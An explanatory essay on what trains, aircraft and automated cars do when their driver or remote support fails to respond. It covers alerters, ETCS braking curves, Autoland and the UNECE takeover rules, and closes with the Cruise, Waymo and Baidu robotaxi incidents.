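At Waterfall, about 70 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the moment the train overturned. A study for the inquiry calculated that the vigilance control already fitted to some of the state's intercity trains would have braked the train to below its overturning speed. Only alerters of this kind, which adjusted to the train's speed and the driver's actions, could complete their cycle in under a minute, so a simpler one might have acted too late. The investigators warned that on other stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous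 speed before any alerter would react, so they did not regard alerters as a complete substitute for the dead-man's control.

### Spuyten Duyvil

Ten years later, a commuter train derailed at Spuyten Duyvil in New York City because its driver (in American usage, the engineer) had fallen asleep. Four people died. The train entered a curve with a 30 mph limit at 82 mph. Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailment of Metro-North Passenger Train 8808* gives the times from the event recorder:

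| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:14:37 | Engineer moves the throttle to full power, his last recorded action |
| 7:15:41 | Train reaches the 70 mph limit and keeps accelerating |
| 7:16:45 | Train enters the 30 mph section at 79 mph |
| 7:16:56 | Recorder stops as the train derails |

The train ran for 139 seconds after the engineer's last action. An alerter that followed the US formula would have sounded within 70 seconds, even if the train had been travelling at only 40 mph when he opened the throttle. That would have left more than a minute to wake him or apply the brakes.

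The train had an alerter, but it was in the locomotive. On southbound trips the locomotive was at the rear, and the engineer sat in a cab at the front that had only a dead-man's pedal, according to WNYC's *Metro-North Safety Features Differ by Direction* (2013). No rule required an alerter in that cab. ISHN's *NTSB* reports that investigators found the pedal moved and released normally, so the engineer's foot presumably stayed on it while he slept.

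The two federal agencies that investigated disagreed about whether the engineer was fatigued. The Federal Railroad Administration entered his hours into a scheduling model and concluded that fatigue was unlikely. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Metro-North Railroad Derailment* (2014) concluded that he had fallen asleep because of undiagnosed severe sleep apnea, made worse by a recent move from night to early-morning shifts. The Board's account is more convincing because the scheduling model uses hours of work and rest and cannot detect a medical condition. For the same reason, a railway that relied on rosters to identify sleepy drivers would have missed this engineer.

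### Answering by habit

An alerter might not have saved the train, because people can press a button without being fully awake. Recorder data show that earlier in the same trip, the engineer closed the throttle at 70 mph and coasted for more than four and a half minutes, slowing to 47 mph. If he touched no other control in that time, an alerter would have sounded about six times, though he had nothing to do. After years of such alarms, a driver can press the button out of habit, even while distracted or between brief spells of sleep.

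The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, cautioned that vigilance controls may be less effective on metropolitan lines because trains run close together and drivers already have a heavy workload.

One remedy is to make responding take more effort. Under the US rule for high-speed trainsets, in FindLaw's *Alerters*, an engineer who has let the alerter apply the brakes must both press the button and give a brake command through the controls to release them. Another remedy is to monitor the driver directly. Seven passengers died in a tram crash in Croydon, south London, after the driver apparently had a microsleep. British tramways then began trials of a camera-based device that detects sleepiness. Carmakers use similar cameras.

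Britain's main-line railway had a more serious version of the problem, because pressing the button there cancelled the automatic braking. British Railways began installing the Automatic Warning System in the 1950s. A magnet on the track before each signal makes a bell ring in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn sound if it is yellow or red. If the driver does not press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the train brakes. Pressing the button stops the horn and leaves a yellow and black disc on display as a reminder, but stopping the train is then up to the driver alone.

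This protects against a driver collapsing, but it does little when a driver presses the button and then forgets the signal. The horn is the same for yellow and red signals. On a busy line, a driver may pass one yellow signal after another, cancelling the horn each time, and can then cancel it just as automatically at a red. In 1999 a driver at Ladbroke Grove in west London cancelled the warning for a red signal and drove past it into the path of an express. The collision killed 31 people.

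By the end of 2003, Britain had fitted its rail network with the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast or passes it, even if the driver has answered the warning horn. The train often stops past the signal, in the stretch of track that railways keep empty beyond it. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) compares systems that react only after a train passes a red signal to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

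### Braking curves

The European Train Control System (ETCS) avoids this by calculating backwards from the place where the train has to stop or slow down. Track equipment sends the train the location of the next stop or speed limit. Several times a second, the onboard computer calculates the last point on the track where the fallback, emergency braking, could start and still be enough. If the train reaches that point too fast, the computer brakes, whatever the driver is doing.

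The computer sets several other points before that one. At the first, it signals the driver to begin braking. If the driver does not, the train exceeds the permitted speed, and a warning sounds soon afterwards. The emergency brake is the last step. Some trains apply the service brake, the one used for ordinary stops, before it because frequent emergency braking can damage the wheels and the track.

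A passenger train's driver gets nine seconds between the first indication and the permitted-speed limit, and another four before the emergency brake. Freight drivers get longer, because their brakes take more time to build up force. The agency's worked examples, all on a slight downhill slope and without automatic service braking, give these distances:

| Train | Speed | Time for the driver | Distance in that time | Distance from emergency brake command to stop |
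|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed passenger | 300 km/h | 13.0 s | 1,083 m | 6,430 m |
| Conventional passenger | 160 km/h | 13.0 s | 578 m | 1,529 m |
| Freight, faster brake setting | 160 km/h | 19.3 s | 858 m | 2,103 m |
| Freight, slower brake setting | 100 km/h | 23.7 s | 658 m | 1,531 m |

The freight train brakes more slowly, so it needs as much distance to stop from 100 km/h as the passenger train does from 160 km/h. With lineside signals, every driver starts braking at the same place, so trains with weak brakes have to run more slowly. ETCS lets these trains run at the line's normal speed and has them start braking earlier instead.

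Much of the last column is a safety margin. For the high-speed train, the computer assumes wet rails and brakes so weak that only one emergency stop in a billion would be weaker. Together these assumptions reduce the deceleration used in the calculation to little more than 70 percent of the nominal figure, before allowing for the slope. The computer also assumes that the train is going slightly faster than the speedometer shows. The infrastructure manager chooses how cautious to be about the brakes, but more caution reduces capacity because longer braking distances force trains further apart. At 300 km/h, each extra second given to the driver adds 83 meters to the stopping distance.

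The 13 seconds are not much more than the ten that UNECE gives a car driver. ETCS can allow so short a time because it does not depend on the driver's response. It stops the train in the same way whether the driver has fallen asleep or misjudged the speed, and pressing a button does not postpone the stop. The agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) still uses the same set of limits.

American railways have long had simpler systems that brake automatically. The Federal Railroad Administration's *STC Compliance Manual* (2012) describes automatic train stop, which brakes until the train stops, and automatic train control, which can also enforce a speed restriction. In 2008, Congress required many main lines to install positive train control, which works more like ETCS. It calculates the braking distance to the next stop or speed limit, warns the engineer, and applies the brakes if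 the engineer does not slow the train in time.

The NTSB listed the absence of positive train control as a contributing cause at Spuyten Duyvil. Eight days after the derailment, without waiting for positive train control, Metro-North changed its signal circuits to enforce the 30 mph limit on that curve, and it did the same at five other curves and five movable bridges. It also began putting alerters in the cab cars that lacked them. The signal change would have been more useful than an alerter on the day of the accident, because it would have slowed the train without first having to wake the engineer.

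### When the vehicle cannot stop

An aircraft in flight has no emergency brake, so its fallback must keep it flying. A drone's remote pilot may be awake but unable to answer because the radio link has failed. Operators therefore load a lost-link procedure before takeoff. After a set time without a signal, the drone typically flies a planned route to a holding point, circles while it tries to reconnect, and then returns to land. In some cases, the last step is to end the flight deliberately over empty ground. In the United States, a large drone also transmits a transponder code so that air traffic controllers know the link is lost and can keep other aircraft off its planned route.

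Fuel limits how long a drone can circle. If it has enough for 120 minutes, needs 50 minutes to reach its landing site and keeps 20 in reserve, it can wait 50 minutes for the link to return before it has to fly home. This is the same calculation as for the overflowing tank.

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, or fly into the ground because they are concentrating on something else. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, without checking whether the pilot is responsive. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

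A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses 125 meters of height every second. If it then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, it loses roughly 210 meters more before it is level. If it must first take one second to roll upright, the recovery has to begin about 335 meters above the ground, or 2.7 seconds before impact at the original rate of descent. Drivers in the simulator studies took about that long on average to make a first input after a takeover request.

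The fighter jet's recovery system deliberately waits until almost the last moment to intervene, because a pilot may have good reasons to dive steeply or fly low, and earlier interventions would spoil those maneuvers. Engineers at industrial plants, by contrast, often allow an automatic shutdown only half of the available time. The designers of the jet's system ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing every possible crash. Pilots would probably switch off a system they found a nuisance. The choice seems to have worked, since the system had saved more than ten pilots by the early 2020s. Unlike most other fallbacks, its recovery takes only seconds, and the pilot can then carry on flying.

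A light aircraft with an incapacitated pilot needs a longer fallback, because someone or something has to land it. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that in 2024 a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A, a twin-engine turboprop, after the pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest, but few passengers could do that. Anyone on board can press a button to start Garmin's Autoland, which chooses an airport, contacts air traffic control and lands the plane. It can also start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or if it determines that the pilot is incapacitated.

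Garmin Autoland's first real emergency was more ambiguous than the pilot incapacitation its designers had mainly prepared for. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that both pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but Autoland engaged when the cabin air became too thin. The system then broadcast "pilot incapacitation" and announced that it would land near Denver in 19 minutes.

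The pilots could have switched Autoland off, but they left it on and watched, ready to take over, because they were in cloud over mountains with ice forming and did not know why the pressure had failed. They also could not keep parts of Autoland on and fly the rest themselves. It landed the aircraft safely. The system had correctly detected the danger but wrongly treated the pilots as unresponsive. This mistake did little harm because the fallback was a normal landing at a suitable airport.

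By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts that flight as the only recorded activation outside tests and demonstrations. One success is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often the system would fail. Two conscious pilots also monitored the flight, so Autoland has yet to land an aircraft in a real emergency with nobody able to take over.

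## What a car must do when its driver does not respond

Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop when its driver doesn't respond, but it has to stop among other vehicles. UNECE Regulation No. 157 therefore sets out the steps, from the first warning to when the driver may switch the system on again.

### From the request to standstill

The table shows the sequence of steps for a car travelling at 130 km/h whose driver never reacts, assuming the system starts each step as soon as the rules allow and brakes as hard as they normally permit.

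| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and stops any film or game on its own displays |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a jolt of the brakes |
| 10 s | Starts the minimal-risk maneuver, turns on the hazard lights and brakes at 4 m/s² |
| 13 s | May start changing lanes toward a better stopping place |
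| 19 s | Comes to a standstill, if it has stayed in its lane |

At 60 km/h the car would stop after about 14 seconds. The driver can take over at any point in the sequence.

The ten seconds are a minimum, and UNECE sets no general maximum. Except before a planned event, a maker could let the car wait 20 or 30 seconds for a response, as long as it can still drive safely. A longer wait might help a driver who is slow to wake up on a clear road, although the system has usually made the request because trouble is likely.

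The car may begin the maneuver at once after a severe failure, such as a broken electronic control unit, a loss of power, failing brakes or a tire that suddenly loses pressure. The loss of a single sensor doesn't normally count. The exception makes sense because a system with a failed control unit may not be able to keep steering for another ten seconds. UNECE lets the manufacturer choose which failures trigger an immediate stop, but the manufacturer must declare them in advance. After such a failure the car may also brake harder than 4 m/s².

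If the system can change lanes, it must head for the lowest-risk stopping place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder, an emergency bay or the slowest lane. It normally has to wait three seconds after the maneuver begins before changing lanes, but it may do so sooner if, for example, the shoulder is about to end. During the lane change it uses its indicators instead of the hazard lights. It should not make a vehicle behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s², a slightly higher limit than the 3.0 m/s² UNECE sets for an ordinary lane change.

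When the rear sensors detect nothing in the next lane, the system has to assume that a vehicle is approaching at the very edge of their range. It must assume a speed of 30 km/h above the limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. For a move to a slower lane, the gap it needs is roughly:

gap = 0.4 s × Δv + Δv² / (2 × 3.7 m/s²) + 0.5 s × v

Here v is the car's own speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, a car doing 100 km/h needs a gap of 58 meters, and one that has slowed to 60 km/h needs 124 meters. A car that brakes before looking for a gap therefore needs rear sensors that reach twice as far. On a hard shoulder, the other vehicle's assumed speed is much lower, at most 80 km/h, so the required gap rarely prevents the move.

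Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car will not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the automation until they restart the engine.

This lockout is mild because a driver who slept through a request can restart the car and immediately switch the system back on, provided their seat belt is fastened and the car detects that they are available. The restart shows that someone is awake but doesn't address why the request was missed.

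### What counts as an answer

On British trains, drivers could cancel a warning by pressing a button and then forget the signal. Under UNECE's rules for cars, however, a driver cannot silence a takeover request by acknowledging it. The request continues until the driver has switched the automation off or the minimal-risk maneuver has begun.

The driver can switch the automation off with a dedicated control, which must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The system must also make sure that the driver is in control of the steering at that moment. The driver can also switch it off by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a request, taking hold of the wheel while paying attention is enough. The system treats the driver as attentive if they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or have turned their head toward the driving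 task.

If the driver presses the brake pedal without holding the wheel, the car slows but the system keeps steering. Many takeover experiments would count that press as a completed takeover. The legal test is stricter, which is sensible because a startled driver may brake before looking up.

Once the driver has taken over, the car must not switch to another assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because drivers might believe the car was still driving itself. The manufacturer may phase out steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays active. Apart from that, the driver gets the whole task back at once, although steering took about eight seconds to settle in the simulator studies by Gruden and colleagues.

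### Checking that the driver is still available

A sleeping driver can't answer a request, so the system must check beforehand that the driver is able to respond. It must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available, each within the last 30 seconds. Blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movement, and use of the car's controls can all count. Makers choose the combination and must justify it with evidence.

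If the signs are missing, the car immediately gives a distinctive warning. If the driver still hasn't reacted after 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. Suppose a driver collapses on a clear motorway. If the car takes as long as the rules allow to issue the request, and then starts the maneuver as soon as it may, the sequence looks like this:

| Time since the last signs of availability | Step |
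|---|---|
| 30 s | The warning starts |
| 45 s | The takeover request starts |
| 55 s | The minimal-risk maneuver may start |
| 64 s | The car stops from 130 km/h |

By then the car has travelled just over two kilometers, but its automation is working normally and can still brake for traffic. At that speed, a train's alerter under the US formula would also sound after about 30 seconds, but the train may have nothing else to slow it before a curve. The danger for the car is that something else goes wrong during those 64 seconds, when nobody is able to help.

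The system also has to give the warning if it can monitor fewer than two signs. This is the safe choice, but it can cause false alarms. For example, a driver wearing sunglasses may have to show repeatedly that they are awake. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told the US road safety regulator that driver-monitoring systems perform unevenly in different light and that eyewear can interfere with them.

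A driver who blinks and moves while watching a film passes the test, as UNECE intends. But even a correct result doesn't show how long that driver needs to put down a phone and understand the traffic.

### From traffic jams to 130 km/h

The original regulation took effect on 22 January 2021. It limited the system to 60 km/h and required a car whose driver did not respond to stop in its own lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the proposal that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes. UNECE adopted the proposal in 2022 as the 01 series of amendments, which has applied since 4 January 2023.

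A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the minimal-risk maneuver, because stopping in a fast lane is much more dangerous than stopping in a traffic jam. Slower systems don't need this ability. The car should change lanes only if that lowers the risk, so even a car approved for 130 km/h may stop in its lane in dense traffic or where there is no shoulder.

A supplement that UNECE adopted in 2025 tightened the rules for ordinary lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). The system may make them only on roads where it can assess and handle the speed of vehicles coming from behind. For buses and trucks, the target lane must also have a speed limit for all types of vehicle. On German motorways without a limit, a car may approach much faster than a truck's rear sensors can handle. The supplement also clarified the system's status after an engine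 restart, but it did not change the ten-second period.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. UNECE's forum for vehicle rules adopted a much broader regulation, Regulation 185, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It applies to automated driving systems in cars, vans, buses and trucks. It will enter into force when the United Nations objection period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object.

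The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, for countries such as the United States where makers certify their own vehicles. The regulation has no direct effect in those countries, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it into national law, and must give written reasons if it finds that it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027. A binding American waiting time is therefore unlikely soon.

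According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the security company AUTOCRYPT, if a feature needs a fallback user, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. Regulation 157 imposes the same basic duty.

The readiness check raises the same difficulty as the older driver monitoring. The January 2026 draft of the global regulation required the user to be "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation took this to mean not sleeping, and not reclined or too far from the controls, but complained that the draft didn't define the terms clearly enough. The complaint is fair, because a driver who has just nodded off for three seconds might pass in one maker's car and fail in another's.

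Users also have to be "suitably engaged" before they get control, which depends partly on where they are looking. The draft guidance divides the area a user might look at into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The user may have to check one zone or several, depending on the feature and the situation (GlobalAutoRegs summarizes the proposal). For a driver about to change lanes around a crash, checking only the windscreen would not be enough.

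Features that don't need a fallback user pose the opposite problem, because a passenger may ask for control when unfit to drive. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, pointed out that the text could be misread as requiring the system to hand over control on request. They want the system to start a handover only if it determines that the person is available.

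Several questions about the stop remain open. In October, Britain asked what counts as a mitigated risk condition, whether the feature should switch off afterwards, and what duties follow. It also noted that the rules don't cover reactivating a system once a fault has cleared. Regulation 157 is clearer on reactivation, because its lockout lasts until the next engine start.

The original versions of the rules also do not address remote assistance, according to the working group that wrote them. Britain has suggested possible requirements for how a vehicle should behave when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. The omission is a serious gap for vehicles that rely on an operations center, because an unanswered request to the center is just as foreseeable as an unanswered request to a driver.

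### Whether the ten seconds survive

Regulation 185 probably does not set a fixed figure for what a car must do when its driver does not respond. It relies on a safety case, in which the maker argues, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that the drafts depend more on the safety case, the maker's management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also describes the global regulation as avoiding a single performance metric.

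In the October proposals, Canada and its partners similarly want the system to start the fallback if the user is not suitably engaged once "the time available for transition" has expired. That time would depend on the situation, unlike the ten-second minimum, which is the same for every car and driver. If there is too little time for a transition, the system would go directly to the fallback. Cars approved under Regulation 157 keep their ten-second minimum.

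GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment to the global regulation that sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on the fallback, a figure carried over from Regulation 157. It is easier to agree on how hard a car should normally brake than on how long it should wait, because the waiting time depends on the driver as well as the vehicle.

A variable time limit would let a car begin slowing down early if it detected that its driver was asleep, or give a slow driver longer on an empty road. But a fixed limit is easier to verify, because an inspector can check ten seconds with a stopwatch, while a maker that chooses its own limit, such as six seconds, has to show that it is long enough.

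Showing that takes many test drivers. If the true share of drivers who miss the limit is p, the chance that n independent drivers all meet it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test with 20 drivers and no failures, about the usual size for a takeover experiment, only rules out a share above 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out one in 100 takes 299 drivers without a failure, and ruling out one in 1,000 takes almost 3,000. The fallback protects drivers who miss the limit, but each miss leaves a car standing somewhere on the road, so the maker ought to know how often that will happen.

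The draft guidance is inconsistent on fallback testing. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed removing references to user numbers and statistical methods from the explanation of how much testing is sufficient. On the same day it proposed, in another passage, that makers should explain their participant numbers with calculations and should not test only on engineers. The second approach is better because the evidence on takeover times shows that small groups and trained drivers can give misleading results.

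Some of the October proposals would restore steps that Regulation 157 already spells out. The warnings would have to escalate if the user doesn't re-engage, and the car would have to suspend films and games at the start of the handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposals would also clarify that an early notice telling the user to get ready does not start the handover. A car could then give a first signal a minute ahead without using up handover time.

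Another proposal goes further than Regulation 157. The system would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could take back full control if the vehicle was being driven unsafely. This fits the evidence that drivers need several seconds to settle after a takeover. It also creates a new risk, because the system's assessment of what is safe may differ from the driver's, and the driver may not know which of them is steering. Under the same set of proposals, the system would have to tell the user promptly when it has cancelled a handover and why.

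### China and the cars that makers have sold

China is writing its own regulation. Its representative told a UNECE meeting in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. A maker that designs a car to meet Regulation 185 may therefore have to change how the car reacts when its driver does not respond before selling it in China. In December 2025, China issued its first conditional permits for Level 3 cars, to one Changan model for speeds up to 50 km/h and one Arcfox model for speeds up to 80 km/h.

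Elsewhere, few carmakers have offered Level 3 systems. Honda leased 100 Legend sedans with a Level 3 system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. BMW followed with the 7 Series in 2024. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and shifted its focus to a Level 2 system.

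None of these systems came near the 130 km/h that UNECE has allowed since 2023. So far, the ten-second rule has mostly applied to a small number of expensive cars at moderate speeds, and there is little experience of how often their drivers fail to respond.

### When the driver is supposed to be watching

Far more cars have Level 2 systems, which Regulation No. 171 covers. Under the regulation, these systems support the driver but do not replace them. The car therefore warns a driver who stops watching the road, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the driver still does not respond, the warnings get stronger, and the car finally stops.

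In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed looser rules for these systems. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and let the car overtake without asking for confirmation. In return, the system checks that the driver is looking ahead. The driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does.

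ETSC objects that drivers can watch the road without paying attention to it, and that people become less attentive as a system becomes more capable. ETSC is a campaign group with a position to defend, but the second point matches what railways have found with alerters. The objection also exposes a weakness in the fallback, because a Level 2 car stops for an unresponsive driver only if it detects that the driver is unresponsive. Someone who stares at the road while thinking about something else does not trigger a warning from the camera, and the car may need that person's help without detecting that it does.

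## When stopping the vehicle is itself dangerous

When a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car usually stops, and most rules treat that as the safer state. However, the UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) called a vehicle that stops in its lane "a risk to vehicles approaching from behind" and described such a stop as the final option. To make these stops rarer, the government proposed a legal duty to respond, so that a driver who ignored a takeover request could be in breach of the motorway traffic regulations. This duty might persuade a driver who is watching a film to take over, but it can't prevent a stop when the driver has collapsed.

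The assessment contains no collision figures, but we can estimate how much room the next driver needs. Exponent, an engineering consultancy whose crash analysis appears in a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), puts drivers' response time to an unexpected hazard at night at roughly two to three seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 63 to 94 meters in that time, and another 70 meters if it then brakes at 7 m/s². A driver who sees the hazard lights from 300 meters away has plenty of room to stop, but one following two seconds behind a van may not see them until the van swerves out, little more than two seconds before reaching the stopped vehicle.

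Each approaching vehicle could hit the stopped car, so the danger also depends on how long the car stays there. If someone is in the driver's seat, they may wake up and drive off. A driverless car stays until its own software, a remote assistant or a recovery crew gets it moving.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

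Exponent traced this to a mistake about where the impact had occurred. Cruise's software would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it mistook this one for a side collision and tried to stop in the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors. They detected only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

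The fallback therefore relied on the same faulty picture of the scene that had made it necessary. A backup computer working from the same data would probably have made the same choice. The maneuver ended because of a different kind of evidence: the wheel sensors detected one wheel turning out of step with the others. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the wheel data, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

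The car did not request human help before it moved. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. On a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting even a minute would have done little more than block a lane. He suspects that Cruise made its cars quick to move because earlier stalled robotaxis had drawn so much criticism.

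A human might also have answered wrongly. One remote operator saw the woman on the hood and heard the bumps, yet Cruise first logged the crash as minor, apparently because the remote team had described it that way. But even a wrong answer from the remote team in Arizona would have left her no worse off than if the car had sent no question.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not told regulators plainly about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the defect was that the car tried to pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was.

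### One power cut and many questions

Waymo's cars wait for their remote staff, which caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that a car with an open request waits until someone deals with it, and mentions no time limit.

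This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at the junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were due to ordinary congestion, and more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right because only 829 were there. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic, and it has not said how long a typical request went unanswered.

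Such a system can work for hours and then become overloaded. Suppose 500 cars share 20 remote assistants. If each request takes an assistant half a minute, the 20 assistants together can answer 40 requests a minute.

| How often a moving car asks | Cars waiting at any moment | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 minutes | 5 | 0.5 minutes |
| Every 10 minutes | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes | 300 | 7.5 minutes |

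The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then most of the fleet is stopped at junctions. Doubling the number of assistants would cut the figures in the last row to 100 cars and just over a minute. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but not how many were working that evening.

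Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* identifies two things that could make the delays worse. Companies in this industry often sort and assign requests poorly when they get more than their staff can handle. Stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, so staff may answer a request from a car that can't move until they have also answered the one in front.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a car themselves before more units could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

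The power cut filled the streets with stationary cars and also made it more important to keep the streets clear, because emergency calls that day were about 40 percent above average. A passenger in one of those cars was probably quite safe, but the harm fell on people the car's software could not be expected to account for, such as patients waiting for ambulances.

A similar but smaller problem had occurred in the city on 8 June 2025. During another emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

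Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December jams looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the hotline and the late suspension. But the rule that a car waits at a junction until someone replies is part of the design, and it depended on the operations center's capacity to reply.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in questions about dark traffic lights, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. The company's product director told city supervisors that cars in that region no longer need to ask at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the made-up fleet, removing nine in ten questions would bring the last row of the table back to the level of the first without any new staff. San Francisco has also asked regulators to require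 emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to have companies rehearse them with the city.

### Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and blamed a system malfunction. Four weeks later, Baidu had not commented on the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

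We can therefore only guess what the cars' software had detected. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that trouble with the cloud connection or a software flaw set off a "safe stop" in every car. If the connection was at fault, the same problem may also have cut the cars off from the people who could have helped.

Help on the ground was slow as well. AP reports that one passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and when the passenger pressed the SOS button, they were told that staff were on their way. That passenger could open the door and leave, but others could not get out because of the passing traffic (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis*), and some sat there for hours.

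Police reported no injuries, but the British worry about traffic from behind proved realistic. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions, and online videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of stalled cars. These collisions show that hazard lights don't always prevent rear-end crashes, though a few collisions among 100 stops, on one evening in one city, aren't enough to estimate a collision rate.

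The authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since resumed issuing permits after a safety review. In August 2026, OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) recorded a proposed road safety law with specific requirements for autonomous vehicles and their makers.

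### Choosing where to stop

A car with spare equipment doesn't have to stop wherever its main system fails. Cruise had ranked its cars' responses by how well they could still drive:

| What the car can still do | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Everything, with a harmless fault | Finish the day's work |
| Drive safely, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
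| Drive with reduced performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Drive only on the backup system | Slow gradually while steering clear of places such as junctions |
| Almost nothing, because the main driving system has failed completely | Stop quickly in its lane |

This order is sensible, and it makes stopping in the lane the last resort. It requires a second set of equipment, which the company has to buy, test and maintain. The ranking also depends on the car detecting its own faults. Before the October 2023 crash, the car was not in a degraded state, and it went wrong because it misinterpreted its surroundings.

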